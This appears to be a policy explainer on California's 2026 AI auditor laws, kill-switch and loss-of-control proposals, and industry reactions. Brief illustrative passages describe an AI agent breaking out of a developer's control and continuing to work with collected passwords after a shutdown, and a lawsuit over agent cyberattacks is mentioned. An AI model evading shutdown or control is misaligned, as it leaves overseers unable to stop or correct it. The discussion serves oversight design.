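Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, favored third-party evaluation as a check on what companies report about themselves. It recommended a "safe harbor", legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, because a company's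 terms of use can expose them to a lawsuit or a suspended account. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have some similar protection. The group took no position on any particular bill.

SB 53 follows much of this advice, including on whistleblowers and incident reporting, but it contains no safe harbor. An earlier version included an annual audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary to check whether a large developer followed its own safety protocol, and would have sent the results to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the audit before Newsom signed the bill, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

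SB 53 still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, an approach Newsom had criticized in SB 1047. He may have minded this less because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans.

### Privacy, employment and children's safety rules

Auditors could also check compliance with regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in September 2025. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology in place of human judgment for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care must tell people, explain its decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses must assess the risks before they use personal data to make decisions this way. Those that handle a great deal of personal data must also have yearly cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due between April 2028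 and April 2030, depending on revenue.

A risk assessment is the company's own analysis, so a rule that requires one does not require an audit. A company's employees may conduct the cybersecurity audit if they are sufficiently independent. That audit covers the protection of personal information, whether or not the company uses AI.

If an outside firm examines controls on an AI system as part of the cybersecurity audit, that part of its work looks like a covered AI audit. The firm probably wouldn't need to register for it, because AB 1405 must not affect audits required by rules operative before its effective dates, and the privacy regulations took effect in January 2026. But a firm hired to check whether people can really opt out of automated lending decisions would have to register from 2029, because no earlier rule requires that audit.

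SB 947, signed by Newsom on 30 September according to WilmerHale, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Starting in July 2027, a person must corroborate the decision when the employer relies primarily on such a system, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). An auditor could check 50 dismissals for evidence that a manager had considered anything besides the software's score.

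Another new law, AB 1709, restricts addictive features on social media for users under 16. If a platform's recommendation software meets California's broad definition of AI, checking that the platform has the required restrictions would also be a covered AI audit.

### Which bills proposed compulsory audits?

Several bills besides SB 1047 and SB 53 would have made outside audits compulsory:

| Bill | Proposed independent audit | Outcome |
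|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yearly, of safeguards for the largest models | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yearly, of whether large frontier developers followed their safety protocols | Enacted without the audit |
| SB 243 (2025) | Regular, of companion chatbots | Enacted without the audit |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Regular, of AI products for children, in an early version | Vetoed |
| SB 503 (2025–26) | Of health care AI that might be biased | Passed by the Legislature without the audit |
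| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Of software that makes or assists important decisions about people | No final vote recorded |
| SB 1119 (2026) | Every two years, of companion chatbots open to children | Enacted with the audit |

AB 1018, by Bauer-Kahan, would have reached the most industries. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* describes a July 2025 version that required developers to measure how accurate their software was and whether it was likely to disadvantage particular groups, and to hire an independent auditor to assess their compliance. In September, the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) announced that she was pausing the bill until 2026, partly for talks with the Governor's office.

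The Senate took up AB 1018 again on 21 August 2026 and amended it a week later, according to FastDemocracy (2026). The bill became ready for a final Senate vote on 30 August, the last action listed in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026). The session closed the next day, so the bill appears to have died. Amendments may already have removed the audit requirement, since the last text was only about 2,300 words long.

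The Assembly privacy committee suggested in July 2026 that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how, and industry groups had made much the same argument. If they were right, AB 1405 should make later audit requirements easier to pass. But SB 1119 is some evidence against this, because legislators wrote it to require audits even if AB 1405 failed.

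### The chatbot law that does require audits

The committee observed that no California bill requiring independent AI audits had become law, which appears to have been correct on 1 July. The Business Software Alliance had written in 2025 that state law already required audits of some government decision systems, but the passage in the Senate analysis does not name one. Perhaps the most likely candidate is the law behind the state's inventory of high-risk systems, but it only requires the Department of Technology to list them. The privacy agency's cybersecurity audits are not specific to AI and are not necessarily independent of the company.

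That changed on 10 September, when Newsom signed SB 1119. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. SB 243 had already required operators to have a suicide-prevention protocol. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, when Newsom vetoed the stricter AB 1064, he promised to develop another bill in 2026 on children's use of AI.

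The text of SB 1119 reproduced by CalMatters (2026) requires an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public launch if that is later, and another every two years after that. The operator also needs an audit before making a substantial change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* describes an earlier version that required annual audits.

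Operators that keep children off their chatbots do not need the audit. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are also exempt until 2032. The revenue exemption spares small companies the expense, but their chatbots can harm children as badly as a large company's can.

Some of SB 1119's rules are easy to audit. For example, a child may chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. An auditor can open a child's account and see whether the chatbot stops at those limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery", which is much harder to assess. The auditor would have to decide what counts as excessive and study many conversations. The audit report must document the testing of the operator's safeguards, so reading the operator's policies would not be enough.

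SB 1119 defines its audit in almost the same words as AB 1405. It contains two versions of the audit section, one to apply if AB 1405 passed and the other if it failed. AB 1405 passed, so the second version has no effect. That version would have required auditors to be competent and free of financial ties to the operator, banned fees that depend on the result, and made the lead auditor certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The version that applies has none of these rules, so the official summary of SB 1119 is misleading in still mentioning perjury.

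Legislators evidently expected AB 1405 to supply the missing rules, which is a strong reason to read its exception for earlier audit requirements narrowly, so that chatbot auditors must register. The wording allows this reading if "effective dates" means 1 January 2027, when both laws take effect, because SB 1119's requirement would then not be operative before AB 1405.

However, most of the first audits will take place before any auditor is registered, because large operators must have their existing chatbots audited by 1 January 2029, the same day that GovOps starts issuing registration numbers. The only rule on who may conduct these audits is SB 1119's definition, which calls for an "independent third-party auditor" without defining independence. Operators could address this by writing AB 1405's independence rules into their contracts with auditors.

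## What did the governor order after signing, and could audits become compulsory?

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered GovOps to speed up its work on both, so auditors may be able to register with the state more than a year before AB 1405 requires it. He also asked for advice on tougher legislation, and two months later GovOps recommended making independent safety testing of AI compulsory. Neither the order nor the recommendations oblige AI companies to do anything. The Legislature would have to pass a new law to do that, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue one from January.

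### The September order

Besides setting the May 2027 deadline for the IVO criteria, Newsom told GovOps to finish building the AB 1405 registry by 1 December 2027 and then start running it. The order published by the State of California cites only the governor's general powers under the state's constitution and statutes as its legal authority. Those powers probably let him hurry an agency he supervises, since the two laws set only the latest dates by which GovOps must finish, but they don't let him change what AB 1405 forbids. The ban on unregistered covered audits still begins on 1 January 2029, so for 13 months auditors could register but would not have to.

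An early registry would also let large chatbot operators choose registered auditors for their first SB 1119 audits. That would have been almost impossible under AB 1405's original timetable.

The rest of the order asks for advice. Newsom gave GovOps until 16 November to report, after consulting the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts, on whether certain changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work. They had to include:

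- placing designated IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, for periodic audits and evaluations
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that frontier developers file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing
- a broader definition of the critical safety incidents that developers must report, to cover cases in which they lose control of a model

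The kill switch revived part of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Kuang attributed Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm about catastrophic harm from AI. The summary above her article said the order told agencies to develop safety regulations, but the article correctly calls them recommendations. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order does not yet require a shutoff.

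Placing IVOs inside laboratories is the most ambitious of the four ideas. Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. An embedded evaluator would have employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, and could study how the developer uses and controls its models internally. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Newsom's order mentions only "periodic" audits and evaluations. An IVO that made a visit every January to Larkspur, the invented developer from the earlier examples, could easily miss an agent that started breaking out in May.

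The proposal to verify developers' documents would have an IVO decide whether the verification standards were adequate, but it does not specify who would do the verifying. Letting an IVO decide this would give private organizations back some of the power over standards that the June 2026 rewrite of SB 813 gave to a state commission.

### What GovOps recommended in November

GovOps took a different view of standards. Its report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's release of 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, gives more of the detail. Most of the recommendations would extend laws that already exist:

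| Subject | Current California law | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of frontier models | Voluntary | Compulsory at every stage |
| Safety standards | Large frontier developers write their own frameworks | The state sets a minimum |
| IVOs | GovOps may designate them and remove the designation | The state licenses them and can revoke the license |
| Critical safety incidents | Developers report within 15 days | Developers report within 48 hours |
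| Emergency shutdown | No express requirement | Developers show that they can shut models down, and the state can order it |
| Use of AI to develop AI | Large developers summarize risks from internal use | Developers disclose the computing power involved, and the state can limit the practice |
| Whistleblowers | SB 53 protects certain employees | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |

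The power to limit the use of AI in developing AI is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. It would work better for models that run on a company's own servers than for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

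The release is unclear about who would have to comply. Its promised baseline standards are for "all AI developers", which taken literally includes a two-person startup making a homework app. But it also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and Newsom had asked mainly about large frontier developers in his order. Compulsory testing at every stage of training makes sense for those developers but not for the startup, so a bill would probably be narrower than the release.

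Even so, it might reach companies that SB 53 treats as small. According to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, the report recommends that heavy spending on AI research be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The change would cover a laboratory that spends $3 billion training a very capable model but has not yet sold anything. Such a laboratory falls below SB 53's revenue threshold, although its model could be as dangerous as a rival's.

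Licensing could also change what being an IVO means, because a license usually permits its holder to do work that others may not. If the Legislature used the word in that sense, an organization that lost its license would lose the IVO title and could no longer perform compulsory audits.

GovOps also suggested that lawmakers consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers would not choose their own. It recommended funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. The surcharge only makes sense if audits are compulsory, because while they remain voluntary it would penalize the companies that buy them.

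### Which auditors could do the work?

A new law would have to specify who may carry out compulsory audits. If registration under AB 1405 were the only requirement, a firm that had never tested a model could sell them. The IVO designation is better suited to technical testing, while ordinary registered auditors could check the developer's records. This would leave the few people who can test frontier models free to do so.

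Many IVOs would probably have to register too. Suppose California required Larkspur to be able to shut down its models within an hour. An IVO could ask Larkspur's staff to shut down a test system without advance notice, and time how long they took. It would also need to check whether copies were still running on a cloud provider's servers, and whether an agent could keep working with passwords it had already collected.

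Today that exercise would not be a covered AI audit unless Larkspur had promised a kill switch in its SB 53 framework. Under the new requirement, Larkspur would need the switch to comply with state law, so testing it would count as a covered audit. An IVO that only tests models can apparently stay off the registry now, but each new legal duty for developers would turn more of its work into compliance auditing.

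AB 1405's unclear exception for audits under earlier laws could undo this. If an audit mandate began in 2028 and a court read the exception to cover any law operative before 2029, the auditors might never have to register or follow AB 1405's independence rules. The Legislature could prevent this by adding one sentence to the new law stating that AB 1405 applies to the audits it requires.

### Does the timetable fit?

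Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. A California law passed in an ordinary session normally takes effect on the following 1 January, so a mandate enacted in 2027 could apply from the start of 2028. Whether any auditors would be ready depends largely on Newsom's order:

| Step | Date under SB 813 or AB 1405 | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| GovOps posts the IVO criteria | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
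| GovOps opens the registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| GovOps designates the first IVO | None | None |
| The ban on unregistered covered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

A mandate that relied on IVOs and started in January 2028 would be unworkable under the statutory dates, because developers would need an IVO on the same day that GovOps had to publish the criteria for choosing IVOs. Under the order, GovOps would have eight months to review applications. That is tight but feasible, because there are few large frontier developers and the state would not need many IVOs at first.

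Becerra could withdraw the order but has little reason to, given his promises on independent verification. A more likely difficulty is that GovOps will have until May to write criteria for voluntary designation while the Legislature debates replacing designation with a license. The agency could reduce the risk of having to rewrite the criteria by making them strict enough for compulsory audits from the start.

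Kuang reported in September that Newsom had also raised the possibility of a special legislative session. A session this winter could pass a law sooner, and a bill with a two-thirds majority can take effect immediately. But no IVO is likely to exist before the middle of 2027. Legislators who want to act quickly could enact the 48-hour reporting rule and the shutdown power first, since neither depends on IVOs, and set a later date for audits.

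### How companies and others responded

Anthropic and OpenAI told Newsom what they wanted before GovOps finished its report. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a 15 October letter in which Anthropic proposed placing outside safety auditors inside leading AI companies. The companies would pay for the auditors through a state-run fund. Independent evaluators would report risks to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The court could stop the model's release, the company's internal use of it or further work on it.

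Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut down its models quickly. But it warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, and it favored narrower steps, such as turning off a single agent or cutting off one customer. These seem more useful in most emergencies, since a developer will hesitate to switch off a model used by millions of people when one agent misbehaves.

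OpenAI sent its own recommendations on 20 October. It supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but did not back court orders to block risky models, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. The two companies therefore agree on much of what GovOps later proposed for audits, and differ more over what the state could do about an alarming audit result. In a September blog post covered by MLex, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had also said the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

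Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Cuéllar had helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group on frontier AI.

The governor's office compiled other reactions in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), and, as one would expect, all are favorable. AVERI asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, and agreed with GovOps that IVOs should first monitor steps toward recursive self-improvement. Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the report a "full-throated endorsement of IVOs", but Fathom sponsored SB 813 and so is not a neutral observer.

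Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, also praised the report, including its treatment of emergency shutdowns, which he had expected to be "kind of silly". He was encouraged that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the IVOs. This means GovOps has postponed two of the questions on which developers and their critics are most likely to disagree.

AVERI did not specify which existing powers it had in mind. Newsom could perhaps require outside testing of AI that state agencies buy, using the purchasing rules he had already used in a March order on civil rights and privacy. That would give companies a reason to accept audits without a new law, though a developer could avoid them by not selling to the state. In the week of the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can punish a company for past harm, but it does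 little to put an auditor inside the company before harm occurs.

The November report recommends that state standards refer to national and international ones, which partly addresses the Business Software Alliance's objection that California is moving ahead of international standards. But the objection would be stronger against a mandate, because a company could no longer ignore a standard it thought was badly written.

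### Will California require audits in 2027?

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She said this before Newsom issued his order, and she was talking about the states in general and possibly Congress, not California's plan in particular.

Becerra's statement is better evidence about California. He called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly with the Legislature on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He added that trust in AI would come from "verification, not pinky promises". He did not list the power to cap recursive self-improvement, but he left room to go further if the evidence supported it. He has not published a bill or committed to a deadline for audits to begin.

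California legislators have usually removed audit requirements from AI bills before passing them, with SB 1119 as the exception. But the incoming governor has now publicly asked for independent verification, and the developers most likely to be audited have said they would accept auditors in their offices. A mandate for large frontier developers therefore seems more likely than not to pass in 2027. It is much less certain that the mandate would closely resemble the November report, especially on who chooses the auditors and what the state may do with their findings.

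In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require third-party audits of frontier developers nationwide. It would also override state laws that place new substantive obligations on developers in this area. SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive because they regulate auditors, but the bill would block the kind of mandate that GovOps has proposed. The bill had not advanced by September, and Gluck did not expect the threat of an override to deter the states.

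Newsom has urged Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states could build on, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Trump seems unlikely to agree, since in September he dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy".

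## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic support the laws, and do the laws favour large companies?

OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the day Newsom signed them and ten days after the Legislature's final votes. Anthropic had backed both by the end of August. Both companies want governments to require outside checks on the most capable AI, and treat the two laws as a step towards that. Nobody has to buy an audit under either law, so critics are mostly wrong about these two when they suspect that large AI companies like such rules because smaller rivals would struggle to afford them. But large developers will probably have more say than startups over who becomes an IVO.

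### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic was a late supporter of AB 1405. It was not on the list of supporters that Senate staff printed on the morning of 26 August, but it was on the next evening's list. CalMatters reproduces both lists. Bauer-Kahan had rewritten much of the bill on 25 August, so Anthropic may have been waiting for the new text. Staff had recorded Anthropic's support for SB 813 by 30 August.

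In its letter on SB 813, quoted on CalMatters, Anthropic explained why California needed both laws. It wrote that AI audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while IVOs can "technically assess advanced AI models themselves". It said this chance to "check the homework" of a developer was critical for safety. The final text of SB 813 distinguishes the two roles less clearly than Anthropic's letter does, since it defines an IVO as a kind of compliance auditor.

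Anthropic asked for stricter rules than either bill contained. It wrote in both letters that there was "more work to be done" to require developers to adopt safeguards that outside experts evaluate.

Anthropic reached this position gradually. In March 2024 it expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing, but thought it was not yet clear what would work, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It wanted to learn from trying out a testing regime first. By June 2026 Amodei was comparing frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed safety tests. Alongside his essay, Anthropic published a proposed framework that would require developers of advanced AI to hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. Anthropic also asked governments to publish standards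 for evaluators and explore licensing them. SB 813's designation scheme is a modest version of that last request.

### OpenAI's endorsement

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, because federal policymakers could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. OpenAI supports SB 813 because it thinks California can help establish those rules until Congress acts. Lehane gave no separate reason for supporting AB 1405.

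He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past, without saying which, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also said that strong safeguards in general make commercial sense, because people and institutions will not adopt technology they do not trust.

OpenAI's wider plan, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", is for states to pass similar laws that become a national baseline in practice, and for Congress then to turn them into federal law. He had already promoted the idea in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). A company that sells the same model in every state has an interest in this, since following one set of rules is cheaper than following fifty. In September he asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned, which was due in December according to The Star's *OpenAI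 pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

OpenAI had been much less supportive of California's earlier bills. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and argued that Congress should regulate AI instead. Senator Wiener replied that the company had not criticized any specific provision, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. In August 2025, while the Legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked California in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* to treat frontier developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI.

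OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter a year after lobbying against it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a post of 21 August, the company called for compulsory monitoring of models during development and for stronger cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the request could help OpenAI look responsible after the break-in at Hugging Face.

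Anthropic's position has changed less. It asked for amendments to SB 1047, and after getting some of them it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Qualified support after amendments |
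| SB 53 (2025) | Lobbied against it; asked for a stricter version in August 2026 | Endorsed in September 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026), with compulsory audits | Supported by 1 July 2026 | Supported by 1 July 2026 |
| AB 1405 | Endorsed on 9 September 2026 | Supported by 27 August 2026 |
| SB 813 | Endorsed on 9 September 2026 | Supported by 30 August 2026 |

The Hugging Face break-in cannot fully explain OpenAI's change of mind about audits, because the company was already supporting the Illinois bill three weeks before it told the public about the incident. But the break-in gave OpenAI a strong reason to be seen supporting outside checks. Endorsing the two California bills also required very little of the company, since they impose no duties on developers and the Legislature had already passed them.

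Because OpenAI endorsed the laws only after the vote, it also avoided publicly disagreeing with a trade association it belongs to, the Business Software Alliance, which was still lobbying against SB 813 in the last week of August. OpenAI may have needed time to decide, but an endorsement before the vote would have been better evidence that it badly wanted the laws.

### Who calls the rules a moat?

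Nair (2026), in the Forkast trade news article *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, applies the phrase "regulatory moat" to both laws. In business, a moat is anything that protects an established company from competitors. Nair argues that OpenAI is using state requirements to build a federal system that only well-funded companies can afford to follow.

Nair wrongly states that SB 813 mandates risk assessments. Nair also treats OpenAI's wish to exempt startups from federal safety rules as a way to protect large companies from competition, which is odd because an exemption spares startups the expense of complying. It could hurt a startup only later, if the startup grew into a frontier developer and suddenly had to comply.

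Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, made a more careful version of the argument to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He was talking about OpenAI's proposals for SB 53, not the auditor laws. He said that if California adopted those proposals and eventually applied them to more companies, smaller developers would have to spend more on staff, monitoring technology and review committees. He accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway.

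OpenAI itself had used this reasoning against state rules in 2025. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it told Newsom.

Critics could also cite Anthropic's explanation of its support for SB 53. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a rule costs those companies little, while a rival that has not adopted the practices must start paying for them. The same could happen with outside evaluation, since Anthropic already gives a team from METR access similar to an employee's. But a company that believes a practice is important for safety would also want its competitors to adopt it, so the explanation does not establish Anthropic's motive.

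### Would small companies fall behind?

Neither law has a size threshold. Audits are optional for a two-person startup and for OpenAI alike, so the laws cannot impose the kind of compliance costs that Kimura described. The startup might still feel pressure to buy an audit if customers came to expect one or if someone sued. A large company could meet that expectation more easily because an audit would cost a smaller share of its revenue.

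But the laws do not give developers a state credential. At most, a company could advertise that a state-designated organization had tested its model. Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, thought even this would be valuable. In support of an earlier version of the bill, it wrote that companies verified by an IVO would "gain a market advantage over competitors". Fathom presented this as a reward for being safe. Critics could read it as an admission that the bill would favour large companies, because a safe company that could not afford verification would miss out.

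It isn't clear that the advantage would go to large companies, though. A hospital already knows OpenAI and may buy from it without an independent assessment, so an unknown startup has much more to gain from one. The startup may benefit more than a large company if an assessment of its product is cheap, but it won't if evaluators charge as much for a narrow medical tool as for a frontier model.

Critics have a stronger case about the working groups that will advise GovOps on the criteria for IVOs. The working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, but startups appear only on a list of parties that GovOps consults "as appropriate", and GovOps could comply by consulting others on the list.

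Startups also lost a seat when legislators dropped the proposed state commission. The June and July drafts reserved one seat for a company with more than 100 workers and another for a company with fewer than 100. The August amendments removed both seats and added the words "including startups and other emerging technology companies" to the consultation list, which was a poor substitute for the small-company seat.

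SB 813 no longer provides for safety rules, so the engineers will not be writing any for their competitors' products. But they could still skew the market for evaluators. For example, engineers from the largest developers might sincerely argue that every IVO should already have experience testing frontier models. Only a few organizations have that experience, mostly because large developers gave them access. If GovOps required that experience, a startup that wanted an IVO's assessment would have to wait for one of those few organizations.

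GovOps can prevent this fairly easily. The law sets only a minimum membership for the working groups, so the agency could also invite engineers from small companies. Two competing startups could even supply the engineers the law requires, although it would be strange to leave out the companies whose models most need testing.

The laws might favour large audit firms more clearly than large AI companies. GovOps estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and AB 1405 lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 100 auditors shared the whole cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A five-person specialist firm might decide not to register at that price, though a global accounting firm could easily afford it. AB 1405 doesn't seem to prevent GovOps from charging small auditors less, and the Legislature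 could cover part of the cost from general funds.

A future audit mandate would have to be assessed separately. If it applied only to large frontier developers, it would mainly burden the incumbents. GovOps's suggestion to include companies that spend heavily on AI research would also cover well-funded newcomers, the kind of rival OpenAI might want to slow down. But for a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on training, a $10 million audit would add only about 0.3%, so the delay would probably matter more than the cost.

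### The trade associations' case

The Business Software Alliance is the only group on the final list of opponents of SB 813. The final list for AB 1405 names it and four others: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The groups mostly argued that California was acting too early. In a joint 2025 letter on AB 1405, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, those four others called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They wanted certified professionals who would face consequences for misconduct, protect companies' secrets and follow clear standards.

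Later amendments met some of these demands. AB 1405 now has independence and competence rules, and GovOps can remove an auditor who breaks them. But it requires no certification, and legislators deleted the draft's detailed confidentiality rules. The groups therefore still had some reason to object. However, staff recorded their continued opposition on 25 August, the day of the main amendments, so some groups may not have had time to reconsider.

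The Business Software Alliance fears that state designation will favor particular testing methods before anyone knows which are best. It also argues that legislators should not assume a third-party audit is the right check for every use of AI. That is a fair point, since an outside audit makes sense for a model that might help someone attack a power grid but would be excessive for software that suggests songs. The laws do not require anyone to order an audit of the song software.

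For high-risk uses, the association would require companies to run risk management programs and do impact assessments. In an impact assessment, a company examines whom its AI might harm and how, then records how it will respond. For example, a bank might test whether its lending software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and correct the software before using it. Companies already do similar assessments for privacy, so they could start before an auditing profession could develop.

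This proposal is stricter than the new laws in one respect, because the assessments would be compulsory. Its weakness is that the company assesses itself. If the bank's staff choose an easy test or leave out an embarrassing result, an outsider reading the assessment may never know. The association presents impact assessments as an alternative to audits, but they are at least as useful when audited, because an auditor could check whether the staff really ran the test.

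The California Chamber of Commerce argued that separate California criteria would raise costs for small businesses that lack the resources to deal with several overlapping audit systems. The joint opposition to AB 1405 had similarly warned of what a Senate committee's summary called "anti-competitive burdens". The most formal accusations that the bills would hurt competition therefore came from business associations, which also represent large companies.

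The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, opposed the laws. This is good evidence against the claim that the laws protect large technology companies in general. If they did, one would expect at least some of these members to have pressed the association to support the laws or stay neutral.

The association's opposition is weaker evidence against a narrower charge, that the laws favor the few companies that build frontier models. Those companies already work with outside evaluators and want other frontier developers to do the same. Most of the association's members sell business software, and their customers might start asking for audits of dozens of different products. The two groups could therefore disagree even if both are acting in their own interests. OpenAI belongs to both groups, and it took the opposite position from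 its association.

The associations do not speak for every business. An Assembly analysis on CalMatters cites a 2024 survey of more than 1,800 companies by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 91% of business leaders said that regular audits were the most effective way to ensure ethical AI. KPMG sells audits, so the figure deserves some caution.

### Why advocates supported the bills

The advocates' main argument was that independent checks need qualified people, and that the state should start creating a supply of them now. In June, the California State Senate's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* quoted Bauer-Kahan as saying that a system of independent auditors would protect communities from AI harms and "unchecked power in the hands of a few companies". She was arguing that the laws would check large companies rather than protect them from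 competition, because without outside auditors the public must rely on what the largest developers report about themselves.

Fathom repeated that IVOs could keep pace with the technology, and claimed that they would put technical experts in charge of the standards. It also hoped that other states would recognize California's IVOs, which could create a national standard in practice if Congress did nothing. OpenAI later made nearly the same prediction about state laws.

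The argument about speed still partly applies to the final law, because an IVO can change its tests without asking GovOps and report the change in its next annual filing. The argument about experts setting standards is much weaker, because the final law gives neither the state nor the IVOs the job of writing safety standards for AI.

The same problem affects the support of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that grew out of the work of eBay's founder. Deb (2026), writing for the organization on 22 June, praised a two-level voluntary system in which the state would choose goals, such as safety and privacy, and independent experts would verify that AI systems met them. Legislators removed the two levels in August. Omidyar Network was still listed as a supporter of AB 1405 after that change, but it is not on the final list for SB 813. It may have lost interest, or staff may have listed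 only groups that wrote about the last version.

Encode kept supporting SB 813 through the same changes, although its request about who appointed the commission became irrelevant when the commission was removed. Transparency Coalition.ai supported AB 1405 from 2025 until the end, though the legislative analyses include no argument from it. Some other supporters had a financial interest. A-LIGN, which backed AB 1405, sells compliance audits, and Eticas, which backed the June version of SB 813, audits algorithms.

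The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, most directly answered the claim that California was moving too early. In a letter supporting the June version of SB 813, it wrote that there were no consistent requirements for testing advanced AI and no reliable standards for who was qualified to do it, and that both gaps would become harder to defend as AI improved. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. It observed that companies were already using AI audits while experts were still developing the technical standards, and recommended that auditors working without settled standards "show their work" so that others could evaluate them. AB 1405 partly does this by requiring registered auditors to publish their procedures, although they may black out trade secrets.

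## Who pays the auditors, and does the payment bias them?

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 provides public money for audits, so a company that wants one will normally choose and pay the auditor. Evidence from other fields suggests that this arrangement biases results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers stopped some factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors and had other people check the auditors' readings. False passes fell by about 80%. The California laws adopt almost none of these changes.

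### What the state will spend

In August 2025, GovOps estimated that running AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The agency expected to spend the money on a public website and on staff to manage data, handle complaints and coordinate enforcement, according to a Senate analysis on CalMatters.

That estimate was for the July 2025 draft, which covered only audits that a state statute required. Senate staff repeated it on 27 August 2026, two days after Bauer-Kahan rewrote the bill, according to CalMatters. The final law covers more auditors and lets GovOps investigate and remove them and write regulations. The estimate is still useful because the website and complaint channel remain GovOps's main tasks, but its lower end now looks too low.

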